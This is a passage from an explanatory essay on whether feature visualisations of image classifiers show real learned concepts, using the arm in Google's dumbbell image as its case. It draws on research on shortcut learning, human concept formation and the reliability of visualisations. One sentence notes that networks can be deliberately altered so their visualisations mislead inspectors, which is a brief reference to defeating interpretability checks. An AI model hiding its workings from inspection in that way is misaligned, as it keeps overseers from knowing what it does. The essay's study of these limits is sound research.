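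Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including CLIP, and give a better idea of the typical effect. Like Xiao and colleagues, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds, but they also measured how distant the object was from the class that the background came from. Their measure uses the weights in a classifier's last layer. If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the list of weights for class *i*, the distance between two classes is

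$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

which is small when the classifier uses similar evidence for both. They rescaled and averaged these distances over ten classifiers.

Accuracy fell steadily in all 35 models as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the closest and most distant pairs. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain or noisy backgrounds, six representative models lost about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. The same six gave the right class for 13% of backgrounds with no object in them, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes. So current models still use context, but most of their accuracy comes from the object.

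Accuracy rose with distance instead of falling on a minority of backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of human life than natural ones. The steady decline also depends on using a classifier's measure of distance. The curves looked quite different when distances came from WordNet or from CLIP's representation of the class names. A pairing that seems odd to a person therefore does not necessarily mislead a network.

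Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and gathers information from them into a summary used for the final answer. In some of its errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the summary did not. Giving the patches more weight raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the sample they analysed. In those cases the network had detected the object and lost it while combining the evidence, so it would be misleading to say that it had failed to learn the object. But most of the decline with distance came from errors in which few patches showed any sign of the object.

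Image models that learn without labels can have the same problem. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, reports that its scientists found Clever Hans effects in several widely used models of this kind. The models' representations often supported correct answers only through accidental features of the data, and common benchmarks did not reveal this.

### Doing a concept's work without being the concept

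A more philosophical version of the same charge is that the network has learnt something that functions like the concept in some situations but isn't the concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, calls this a functional concept proxy, which he defines relative to a set of tasks. The proxy plays the same causal roles as the concept in every task in the set, but not in some task outside it. For example, something inside a network might function like the concept "dumbbell" when the network sorts gym photographs, but not when it sorts photographs of a warehouse.

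Boge sets a modest standard for having a concept. On his account, concepts are fairly stable, open to revision and at least minimally meaningful, and they combine with other concepts. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat plausibly has concepts of both roles, because it can apply either to the same animal. Boge doubts that current networks meet even this standard, and he looks for evidence in the mistakes they make.

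Boge's main example is an image generator that Bau and colleagues studied in 2018. Switching off certain units removed the trees from its pictures, so those units functioned partly as a concept of trees. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and switching those off improved the pictures. Boge argues that a person would never learn to connect beds with greyish-violet smudges. He concludes that the generator had learnt correlations between groups of pixels and had no concept of a bed.

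The arm doesn't fit this argument well. The smudge is meaningless, but most people who know what a dumbbell is also know that people lift dumbbells with their arms. If connecting the two showed that someone lacked the concept, almost everyone would lack it. A defender of the failure reading needs a narrower complaint, and Camp's example suggests one, which is that the network can't separate the dumbbell from the arm. People who connect the two can still think of a dumbbell without an arm, or of an arm lifting a suitcase. As the invented classifier showed, a preferred image with an arm in it doesn't settle whether a network can do the same.

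Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, are even more doubtful that classifiers learn human concepts. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate and handle many kinds of task. A classifier in training faces neither pressure, and shortcuts are enough for simple classification. Freiesleben and König also note that switching off a unit that seems to represent wings may hardly affect how well a network classifies birds.

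But their argument also undermines the evidence from 2015. They warn that wing-like shapes in a preferred image don't prove that a network represents wings. By the same reasoning, an arm-like shape doesn't prove that the network represents arms, and a perfect synthetic dumbbell with no arm wouldn't prove that the network had learnt the human category. If they are right, the failure is widespread, but the arm in the dumbbell images is poor evidence that it occurred.

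### Whose failure it is

The main reply is that the network did what it was trained to do, which was to predict the labels of the photographs supplied. If arms were more common in dumbbell photographs than in others, using them improved its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder", and that shortcuts involve no failure to learn, only a failure to generalise "in the intended direction". The intention is the engineers', and the training data need not reflect it.

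An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports the reply. They trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the label. The network was 17 points more accurate on such pictures than one with ordinary training, but learning to ignore the background made it worse at the original task of classifying ordinary photographs.

Removing spurious features doesn't always reduce accuracy much. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of the spurious components they had identified from the class scores, without retraining, accuracy on the normal test photographs barely changed. Those companions therefore did little for the task while making the classifier prone to errors on empty feeders, so helping with the task is a weak defence of features like these.

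The reply also relies on the training objective being the right standard, but people who use a network seldom care about the objective for its own sake. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learnt to identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance from a metal token in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. The pattern was real and the network used it successfully, but it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals, and a doctor there would be right to say that something had failed.

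It makes sense to attribute that failure to the makers, who choose the photographs and labels and decide what counts as a good enough test. Networks can learn different things from the same data, so the data is not the only cause. Among the ImageNet networks that Păduraru and colleagues tested on peafowl with firemen, accuracy ranged from under 5% for AlexNet, a design from 2012, to over 80% for a more recent transformer. Geirhos and colleagues say that what a network learns also depends on its design, the measure of error and the training procedure. In their star and moon example, a network built to apply the same detectors everywhere in the image could not have taken the shortcut. The makers choose these things as well as the data, which is further reason to look at their decisions.

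The network can therefore still fail to serve its makers' purposes, but a preferred image alone can't establish that it has. Someone must have wanted the network to do something that its reliance on the companion prevents. The case of the empty feeders meets this condition, since nobody wants a bird classifier to find hummingbirds where there are none. For the dumbbells, Mordvintsev and colleagues named no purpose beyond learning the essence. If they mainly wanted the network to label ordinary photographs, a slight preference for arms may have helped. The same preference could be a serious fault in a system for counting unused dumbbells in a gym.

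## The case that the extra part belongs to the category as people hold it

The 2015 verdict rests on the assumption that a dumbbell classifier should ignore arms. In a Straight Dope message board thread titled *Computers on Acid*, a commenter suggested instead that the network had captured the essence of a dumbbell, because it had captured the function along with the form. On this view, a dumbbell is both two heavy discs with a rod between them and something "that is lifted by a muscular arm".

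No researcher seems to have defended this reading of a preferred image in full. The commentator in The Conversation compared Google's images with the way people combine shape, colour and size into a concept, but did not apply the comparison to the arm. A fuller case has to be assembled from research on human concepts, much of it decades older than feature visualisation. It goes roughly like this:

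1. What people know about dumbbells includes how people use them, which is by lifting them in the hand.
2. People therefore tend to photograph dumbbells in someone's hand, and they label those photographs "dumbbell" without a second thought.
3. A network trained on the photographs and labels learns that arms count towards "dumbbell".
4. The arm in the preferred image therefore records how people hold the category.

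Most of the psychology concerns the opening claim, about what people know. This is not enough to support the conclusion, because arms can be common in photographs for reasons unrelated to anyone's concept.

### Essences, family resemblance and prototypes

On the classical theory, a concept is a definition that lists conditions every member meets and nothing else does. "Triangle" fits this theory, but Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that many everyday words, such as "game", do not. *What Is a Concept?*, an online survey of the theories, lists chess, solitaire, ring-around-the-rosie and professional football as games. No single set of conditions covers them all, but they are alike in overlapping ways, as members of a family are. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance.

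Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, turned the idea into a measurement. They took 20 members of each of six categories, such as furniture and vehicles, and asked people to list the attributes of each member. They then gave every member a score:

$$F_i = \sum_a n_a\,x_{ia}$$

Here *x<sub>ia</sub>* is 1 if people listed attribute *a* for member *i* and 0 if they did not, and *n<sub>a</sub>* is the number of members, out of 20, that have the attribute. A chair scores high because it shares many attributes with other furniture. The scores correlated strongly, between 0.84 and 0.94, with other people's ratings of how typical each member was. Rosch called the clearest cases of a category prototypes.

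A class score, like family resemblance, is a weighted sum of features, but the preferred image is not necessarily the network's prototype. An attribute adds to family resemblance whenever it is common within the category, even if other categories share it. In the invented example, arms dropped out of the class score because they were equally common with barbells, but they could still have counted towards family resemblance. The difference between the two measures is reduced a little because Rosch and Mervis also found that the most typical members share the fewest attributes with neighbouring categories.

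In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (1976), Rosch, Mervis and colleagues asked people to describe the movements they make when they use various objects. People make much the same movements with all chairs, but few movements are common to all furniture. Categories at the level of "chair", which is also the level of "dumbbell", therefore group things that people handle in similar ways.

Typicality is weak evidence against a definition, because a category can have better and worse examples and still be exactly defined. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What Some Concepts Might Not Be*, found that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although they know the exact definition of "odd number". Dumbbells could likewise have an essence even if some are better examples than others. Even if they have no essence, that weakens the 2015 verdict more than it supports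 including the arm in the category. A category with vague boundaries still excludes most things, and Rosch's theory gives a reason to include an arm only if people count it among a dumbbell's attributes.

### What the word brings to mind

*Context-Independent and Context-Dependent Information in Concepts* (Barsalou, 1982) helps specify more exactly what people count as part of a category. It separates the properties that a word always brings to mind from those it brings to mind only in a suitable situation. For example, "skunk" always brings the smell to mind, whereas "basketball" makes people think of floating only when that matters, such as when someone needs a life preserver.

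He tested this by having people read a sentence and timing how long they took to judge whether a property was true of the thing it described. They were equally quick to confirm that skunks smell whether or not the sentence had to do with smell. But they were quicker to confirm that a person can walk on a roof if they had just read about a roof creaking under a repairman's weight.

On the category reading, lifting by hand could count as part of the core of the concept if "dumbbell" brings it to mind even in a sentence about a parcel delivery. Barsalou thought that a property may come to mind automatically because of how people typically interact with a thing, and people mostly interact with dumbbells by lifting them. It is therefore plausible that lifting would pass this test, but nobody seems to have run the experiment with dumbbells.

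In *Perceptual simulation in conceptual combination*, Wu and Barsalou (2009) used a more open task. They asked people for the properties of objects named by nouns or short phrases, such as "lawn" or "rolled-up lawn". People mentioned hidden properties less often than visible ones, so a lawn's roots came up more readily when it was rolled up. Wu and Barsalou took this as evidence that people answer by imagining the object. Participants also said a great deal about the situation around the object, although they were asked to describe the object itself. People told to describe a mental picture gave the same mix of properties as people with no special instructions, while people told to give word associations gave a different mix. This suggests that the people with no special instructions were not just saying words that go with the noun.

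Frassinelli and Lenci (2012) report in *Concepts in context* that about 26% of the properties in that work concerned situations. They ran a similar study online with 125 native English speakers and eight nouns: apple, banana, bear, horse, bike, car, hammer and knife. Each noun appeared alone or with a sentence or picture of a setting, such as a market for the apple. The speakers wrote 6,922 properties, of which 52% described the thing itself and 29% described its situation, including locations, functions, actions and participants. Nouns shown alone drew about as many situation properties as nouns shown with a setting.

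The details support the category reading less well than these totals do. Functions, such as a car's use for transport, made up 47% of the situation properties. Participants, such as the monkeys that eat bananas, made up 8%, or about 2% of everything people wrote. Functions also depended less on the setting. Of the functions that people gave when they had a setting, 75% came up in both of the settings for that noun, compared with 52% of the participants. A weightlifter's arm would presumably count as a participant, or as part of an action, and actions made up another 8% of the situation properties. So people think of what a thing is for much more often than they think of who is using it. The instructions may have widened the gap, because they gave functions and typical locations as examples of what to write.

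Another weakness of lists, according to *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), is that people who have no particular use in mind are unlikely to think of many of an object's properties. The paper instead uses judgements about which pictures of objects go together. One dimension that emerges from such judgements is "tool". *Mental representations of objects reflect the ways in which we interact* (2020) reports that when people described this dimension, their answers included "use with hands", but most of the other answers named the tools themselves or their shape, such as "elongated" and "sharp".

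*Object Space is Embodied* (2024) applied the method to coffee mugs. Participants saw three mugs at a time and picked the one least like the other two. The mugs they treated as similar often differed in colour, size, decoration and texture, and the study suggests that they were alike in how a hand would hold them: by the handle, around the body or over the rim. This is the closest of these experiments to the dumbbell, but grip is hard to separate from shape, since a mug's shape largely determines how people pick it up. The result also doesn't show that people represent a hand as part of a mug, because they could represent the mug as graspable without representing a hand.

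### Objects that people make for a purpose

The obvious candidate for the essence of a man-made object is its function. If a dumbbell is whatever people lift by hand for exercise, the lifting would be more central to the concept than the two discs.

Malt and Johnson (1992), in *Do Artifact Concepts Have Cores?*, tested whether an object's function determines which category people put it in. People often refused to call something a boat if it was described as having a very odd physical make-up, even though its makers had designed it to carry passengers over water. They often accepted objects that looked normal but had a different function. Function was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for membership, and appearance mattered a good deal.

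Bloom (1996), in *Intention, History, and Artifact Concepts*, proposed that the maker's intention explains this pattern. On his account, something is a chair if someone intended to make a chair and succeeded. We usually have to guess at the intention, and the best evidence is how the thing looks and what people could do with it. The account explains why a broken clock is still a clock, and why sitting on a crate doesn't make it a chair.

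Both accounts include what the object is for, but not the person using it. If Bloom is right, a dumbbell that sinks with a cargo ship before anyone uses it is still a dumbbell, because its maker intended it for lifting. WordNet's definition is similar: an exercising weight consisting of two spheres and a short bar that serves as a handle. "Exercising" and "handle" both refer to what people do with the object, but neither makes a limb part of it.

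### People use surroundings too

People also use an object's surroundings to recognise it, so responding to arms does not by itself set a classifier apart from them. In *The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects*, Palmer (1975) showed people a scene, such as a kitchen, and then flashed a drawing of a single object. They identified about 80% of the objects that suited the scene, such as a loaf of bread, but only about 40% of those that did not, such as a mailbox of similar shape.

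Davenport and Potter (2004), in *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, showed people an object and its setting in the same photograph for 80 milliseconds. A football player, for example, might appear on a pitch or inside a church. People named 82% of the objects correctly when the setting fitted the object and 68% when it did not. Xiao and colleagues later measured differences in this range in networks, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

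Green and Hummel (2006), in *Familiar Interacting Object Pairs Are Perceptually Grouped*, found that people also identified an object more accurately when a single neighbouring object was positioned to work with it, as when a pitcher tilts towards a glass. A hand around a dumbbell's grip is positioned in the same way.

These experiments undercut one argument for the failure reading, that using a companion is in itself a sign of not having the category. They don't show that the companion belongs to the category. Palmer's kitchen scene helped people recognise bread, but a kitchen isn't part of what makes something bread. People also saw the objects very briefly, so a good guess helped a lot. Given a few seconds, they would have had no trouble recognising the mailbox.

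Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, used images closer to preferred images. Their main set was 48 nonsense patterns that a search program had evolved until a network labelled them with high confidence as familiar objects. A pattern labelled "baseball", for instance, might have curved red stitching on white and no ball. Participants saw each pattern with two labels and tried to guess which one the network had chosen. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Accuracy was above chance for 98% of the participants and 94% of the patterns.

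This gives the category reading some support, because the features that drive a network's answer in these cases are ones that people also connect with the word. But when Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own for *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?* (2020), they found the agreement much weaker and more variable than it first seemed. It depended on which patterns and which alternative labels the participants saw, and for some standard ways of making such images there was no agreement.

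Even the original result doesn't show that people and networks share a category, because the participants were guessing how a machine would label the pictures. Someone who picks "baseball" because of the stitching knows that there is no baseball in the picture. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, reports Zhou and Firestone's own explanation that networks capture what things look like to people but can't distinguish this from what things really are. Buckner adds that this is no surprise, since nobody trained the networks to draw the distinction. Most people would probably guess "dumbbell" for a picture of a flexed arm with a blurred lump in its fist. That would show how well they know the pictures that go with the word, but it wouldn't show what they think a dumbbell is.

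### A part or a companion

People also have a firm sense of what is part of a thing. In *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, Tversky and Hemenway (1984) studied the attributes that people list for categories at different levels. Parts were especially common for middle-level categories such as "chair" and "car", and much rarer for broad categories such as "furniture". Middle-level categories also differed from one another mainly in their parts. Tversky and Hemenway suggested that this is because parts connect how a thing looks with what people do with it. A seat, for example, is both a visible surface and a place to sit.

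Dumbbells fit this pattern well. A dumbbell's parts are the weights and the grip, and the grip exists because of the hand. Someone asked to count the parts of a dumbbell in a photograph of a weightlifter will not count the arm. If the weightlifter puts the dumbbell down, nobody would say that it has lost a part or become a worse dumbbell.

People also recognise a dumbbell on its own at once, and it doesn't look incomplete the way a bicycle without a front wheel does. This is a serious objection to the commenter's claim as stated, because if a lifting arm were part of what a dumbbell is, a dumbbell on a rack should seem like a borderline case. A picture with an arm may even be a worse answer to "draw a dumbbell", since the hand covers the grip.

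Defenders of the category reading can reply that a concept may include something without treating it as a part. People know that dumbbells are for lifting, that a hand goes around the grip and that they usually come in pairs. Someone who knew a dumbbell's shape but not its use would have a poor grasp of the concept. The research on property lists supports this reply, and so does Bloom's theory, which makes purpose central to what an object is.

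The reply is right about concepts, but it also implies that the arm can't show that a network shares the human concept. People hold "has a grip" and "goes with a hand" as different kinds of knowledge. That distinction is part of the concept, and a picture can't represent it.

The reply also makes the category too broad. Dumbbells bring to mind gyms, mirrors, mats and sweat. If everything that comes to mind belongs to the category, then no associated object could count as a mistake, and even a preferred image of a mirror and a mat would be correct. Barsalou's test could exclude some of these, since a mirror probably comes to mind only when people are talking about gyms. The test would include the property of being lifted by hand, but that is not the same as including an arm. A network could show that property in a picture of a dumbbell alone, by giving it a grip about as wide as a palm.

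Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, divides the features that a classifier might use into four kinds: those that define the class, likely cues that people use too, likely cues that people don't use, and spurious features, which are peculiar to the dataset and are neither necessary for the class nor likely signs of it. Arms accompany dumbbells outside the dataset too, so the arm seems to be a likely cue that people also use, whereas Neuhaus and colleagues' definition would make it spurious.

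Freiesleben's definition of a human concept is also broad, requiring only that at least one person uses the concept and can communicate effectively about it. "Dumbbell exercise" easily qualifies. A network whose score rises with both weights and arms may therefore be tracking a human concept, though a different one from the label its makers chose. A commenter who sees the function of a dumbbell in the image and an engineer who sees a mistake could both accept that.

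### Concept, photographic habit and labelling practice

What people know about a category doesn't always determine what they photograph, and what they photograph doesn't always determine what they label, but the argument for the category reading relies on each following from the one before.

Of the possible sources of an extra part, the way people photograph an object is the easiest to mistake for their concept of it. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence's Dreams Look Like* says that arms were often in pictures of dumbbells, but gives no count. If so, the reason may be that people know what dumbbells are for, but it may just as well be that a person lifting a dumbbell makes a better photograph than a dumbbell on the floor.

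Things that regularly appear with an object in photographs may not belong to people's concept of it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models*, looked for the small image patches that most supported each ImageNet class. For the tench, a freshwater fish, these often showed human fingers against a greenish background, and most of the training photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. Fingers appear with the tench as regularly as arms do with dumbbells, and they get into the data in the same way. Yet no theory of concepts would make being held up for a camera part of what people understand by "tench". The same goes for the feeders in the hummingbird photographs, and for a case that Freiesleben takes from work by Kim and colleagues, in which a network relied on women as a cue for "apron". That cue reflects who wears aprons in the pictures, and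 most people would object strongly to making it part of the word's meaning.

So a network can learn to include a hand from photographs whether or not the hand is part of the human concept. The dumbbell differs from the tench because people make dumbbells for lifting, which we already know and don't learn from the image. Suppose everyone began to photograph dumbbells only on racks but kept using them as before. A newly trained network's preferred image would probably no longer include an arm, but the human concept would not change.

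*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the collection was built. The researchers gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and asked online workers whether each one contained the target object. They encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter, other objects or whether something partly hid the target. A worker who accepted a photograph of a weightlifter was therefore confirming that it contained a dumbbell. Neither that answer nor the label the network gets indicates whether the arm belongs to the dumbbell.

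The choice of labels also matters. Only three of ImageNet's thousand standard classes are for people (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver). A photograph that mostly shows a muscular man, with a dumbbell in one corner, can't go under "man" or "arm", so it goes under "dumbbell". If the makers had added a class for arms and let each picture have several labels, training on the same photographs would have rewarded the network for telling arms from dumbbells, without any change in dumbbells or in people's idea of them.

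People's concept of a dumbbell, the way dumbbells are usually photographed and the way the photographs were labelled would all lead us to expect an arm in the visualisation. This makes the category reading more plausible for the dumbbell than for the tench, but also harder to confirm. The evidence on property lists suggests that people do think of lifting when they think of a dumbbell. That knowledge may not have put the arm in the image, though, because ordinary habits of photography and a yes-or-no labelling question would have been enough to produce it.

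## The case that the image reflects the method more than the network

The failure and category readings differ on whether a dumbbell classifier should favour arms, but both assume that Google's 2015 network did. People who prefer the method reading doubt this. A preferred image depends on the network, the search program and the researchers who kept adjusting the program, and a viewer can't tell from the image which of them is responsible for a given detail. Researchers' choices can keep an arm out of the image as well as add one, so a synthetic dumbbell without arms wouldn't prove that a network ignores them.

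### Adjusting the procedure until the images make sense

Crook's essay, on the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, describes two levels of "iterative tweaking". The program tweaks the pixels until the unit responds strongly. The researchers tweak the program, for instance by changing the objective, and keep a change only if the new images make more sense to them than the old ones. The process therefore selects images for how intelligible they are to people as well as for how strongly they activate the unit.

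Crook compares this with the difference between confirmatory and exploratory analysis in psychology. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers decide how to analyse the data before seeing any results. If they instead try several rules for excluding participants and keep the one that makes the result statistically significant, they have explored the data but haven't tested a hypothesis. In feature visualisation, the network's properties correspond to the data, the procedure to the analysis, and the sense that an image is intelligible to the significance threshold. Researchers in this field don't normally commit to a procedure in advance. Crook concludes that their images can't verify a hunch about what a unit does, and that readable images don't show that the network itself is intelligible.

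Even critics of feature visualisation choose settings by eye. For one figure in *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ran three of the six searches for 512 steps but stopped the others after 6, 32 and 6 steps because those images looked best. They report that longer runs gave similar but oversaturated images, and that there is no principled way to decide when to stop.

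It is less clear that this sort of adjustment would produce an arm. It favours recognisable images, and a bare dumbbell is at least as recognisable as one in a fist. Mordvintsev and colleagues also regarded the arms as a flaw. Researchers who adjust a procedure until it produces what they expect would be more likely to remove the arms than to add them, so Crook's argument gives more reason to doubt tidy images than surprising ones. Choosing which images to publish is a separate problem. If someone looks through the preferred images for a thousand classes and publishes the oddest, readers will overestimate how common extra parts are, even if every published image is faithful.

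Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, objects to the constraints themselves, calling them a "pre-interpretation" because they determine what kind of picture the network's response will become before anyone looks at it. A network's internal states need not match anything in ordinary experience, so people can picture them only in terms of something else. A constraint that favours natural images ensures that this substitute resembles a photograph.

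Suppose, for example, the dumbbell score rises for smooth, skin-coloured bands that meet a metal bar at an angle. An unconstrained search might scatter fragments of such bands across the canvas. A constraint that favours smooth shapes could join them into something that viewers see as a forearm. The network would then have learnt something about arms, but less than the picture suggests.

Offert's main example is a set of images that Gabriel Goh made in 2016 from a Yahoo network for detecting pornography. When Goh searched for the images the network scored as least pornographic, he got hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh thought the network's makers had probably used such scenes as negative examples in training, and Offert sees this as a human choice about what counts as harmless. But Goh used an image generator of the kind Nguyen and colleagues had introduced, so some of the scenery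 may have come from the generator.

Offert recommends showing many images instead of a single one. Google's four dumbbell images partly meet this recommendation, but repeated runs of one procedure share any biases it has.

### What people can predict from the images

These arguments give reasons to doubt the images but don't measure how misleading they are. One way to measure this is to test whether people who have studied a unit's preferred images can predict how it will respond to photographs.

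Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how well people could predict what excites channels in Inception-V1, the 2014 Google network that much of this research uses. In each trial, participants saw reference images that excited a channel very strongly and others that excited it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs would excite the channel more. The references were either synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method or dataset examples.

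The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with dataset examples, where guessing would give 50%. With no references, they did little better than guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with dataset examples than with synthetic references. A second experiment with 23 people compared ways of presenting the references. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for dataset examples. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% and 91%, respectively. People familiar with such networks did no better than others.

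Preferred images therefore contain usable information, although Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as possible by choosing photographs from opposite ends of each channel's range. The dataset examples were photographs, like the test images, which might seem unfair to the synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply that such methods are meant to explain what networks do with natural images. The test with a single reference image is the most relevant to a reader who sees one striking picture in an article, and in that test participants shown the synthetic image scored only 15 percentage points above chance.

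People can choose correctly between two whole photographs without knowing which part of a photograph matters. Someone could pick a weightlifter over a lake, for example, without knowing whether the channel responds to arms or to weights. Olah and colleagues had claimed that optimisation has an advantage here because it separates the causes of a unit's behaviour from things that merely accompany them. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs may not reveal whether a unit needs the whole face, but a synthetic image of a lone eye might.

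Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch hiding a different area. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought would excite the channel more. This is close to testing whether covering the arm would lower a network's activation.

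The experiment tested five kinds of reference, with 50 online participants for each. The two lead authors also did every version of the task, to give an idea of the best performance people could reach.

| Reference images | Online participants correct | The two lead authors correct |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| A mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Dataset examples, blurred except for the most important area | 66% | 70% |
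| None | 60% | 62% |

Synthetic images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63% of the time, without any reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that patches of a fixed size and shape can't exactly cover the part that matters, which limits how well anyone could do. Results varied widely between channels, and people did best when the two patches had very different effects.

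Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) set out to find the most that people could learn from such images. Their participants had to match five sets of exemplars, which were natural images. The researchers concluded, in the words of their title, that *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

These experiments measure what people learn from the images, which is not quite the same as faithfulness, since a perfectly faithful image could still be hard to interpret. The 2017 method may also be partly responsible for the weak results, because the magnitude-constrained images that Fel and colleagues developed later did help people predict activations. But the patch experiment is directly relevant to extra parts because it required the same inference that readers make when they see an arm in the preferred image for "dumbbell" and conclude that arms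 affect how the network classifies photographs. Studying the synthetic images made people only slightly better at this inference for the channels in the experiment.

### Different routes through the network

Geirhos and colleagues compared the network's responses to preferred images with its responses to photographs, without using human participants. A good preferred image for "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats in earlier layers too, not only in the final layer, where the program has forced the score up. They tested this on class outputs of Inception-V1, so theirs is the closest of these tests to the dumbbell images.

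For each layer, they ranked the units by activation and measured how well the rankings for two images agreed, which gives a similarity *s*. They then rescaled the results:

$$\text{relative similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{different}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{different}}}$$

Here *s*<sub>preferred</sub> compares preferred images with photographs of the same class, *s*<sub>same</sub> compares photographs of one class with each other, and *s*<sub>different</sub> compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the network processes the preferred image of a cat as it would a photograph of a cat. A value of 0 means it processes the image no more like a cat photograph than it would a photograph of a pizza.

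Comparing all thousand classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten preferred images for each, and compared only a sample of the pairs. The ten classes did not include "dumbbell". The relative similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose in the last third.

Preferred images look strange, so the researchers tested whether any unusual picture would give this result. They repeated the measurement with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In most layers, same-class photographs from those collections still resembled each other far more than the preferred images resembled ImageNet photographs, so a different source alone does not explain the gap.

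Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too strong to apply to an arm in the image. Early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures, and we can learn something from the contents of a preferred image even if its colours are unrealistic. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the early layers but expect networks to process visualisations and natural images similarly in the middle and later ones, where units respond to parts of objects. Similarity did rise in the later layers, although they warn that similar activations there may have arisen in different ways. Similarity measured across a whole layer also doesn't show whether the units that respond to arms behaved normally.

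They use cows to illustrate another limitation of the test, one that matters for extra parts. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. If the unit's preferred image shows a realistic cow on grass, the network will process it much like the photographs, and the image will pass the test even though the cow is irrelevant to the unit. A realistic dumbbell with a realistic arm could pass in the same way, whether or not the arm contributed to the score.

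It is also possible to alter a network deliberately so that its preferred images are misleading while it classifies photographs almost exactly as before.

### What a maximum can reveal about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer can work out about a function from knowing where it is highest and lowest. Here the function *f(x)* is a unit's activation for image *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They assumed that the viewer knows which images produce the highest and lowest activations, and the values of both. Researchers usually know less than this, since real searches tend to stop short of the maximum.

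Without any thought, the viewer could guess that every other image has an activation halfway between the two extremes. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of prediction can be sure of doing better if all the viewer knows is that *f* is a neural network. For any method that turns the four known facts into a prediction *g(x)*, and for any network, there is a network *f′* with the same extreme images and the same extreme activations for which

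$$\max_{x}\,\bigl|f'(x)-g(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

They also considered whether a viewer could at least tell if an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and how strong the assumptions about the function must be for either prediction to be reliable.

| What the viewer knows about the function | Can they be sure of predicting the activation? | Can they be sure which extreme it is closer to? |
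|---|---|---|
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as its inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a constant plus a weighted sum of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a constant plus a multiple of one input | Yes | Yes |
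| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for weighted sums is perhaps the most surprising, but an invented pair of classifiers shows why it is there. Let *b* measure how clearly a bar and weights are visible, from 0 to 1, and let *m* do the same for an arm:

$$f_A = 0.9\,b + 0.1\,m \qquad\qquad f_B = 0.1\,b + 0.9\,m$$

Classifiers A and B both give their maximum score of 1 when a dumbbell and an arm are fully visible, and their minimum of 0 when neither is visible. But A gives a dumbbell alone 0.9 and an arm alone 0.1, while B does the reverse. A is a reasonable dumbbell detector that slightly favours arms, and B is essentially an arm detector. Because they have the same preferred image, nobody could use that image to tell them apart, however faithful it was.

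The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that preferred images usually mislead. It is consistent with Borowski's finding that participants predicted activations much better than chance. Those participants may have been looking at units that happen to behave the way people expect. The theorem implies only that other possible units with the same extremes would have fooled them, and training might rarely produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues leave this open and say that answering it would require a much better understanding of what networks learn in training.

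Geirhos and colleagues did find a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. For 84 units, they measured how sharply the search changed direction in its first few steps. The turn should be gentler for units that behave more like a simple weighted sum. In an earlier experiment, people had tended to score higher on the units with gentler turns (rank correlation −0.36). A different measure of straightness, covering the whole search, showed no such relationship, so they treat the result as preliminary.

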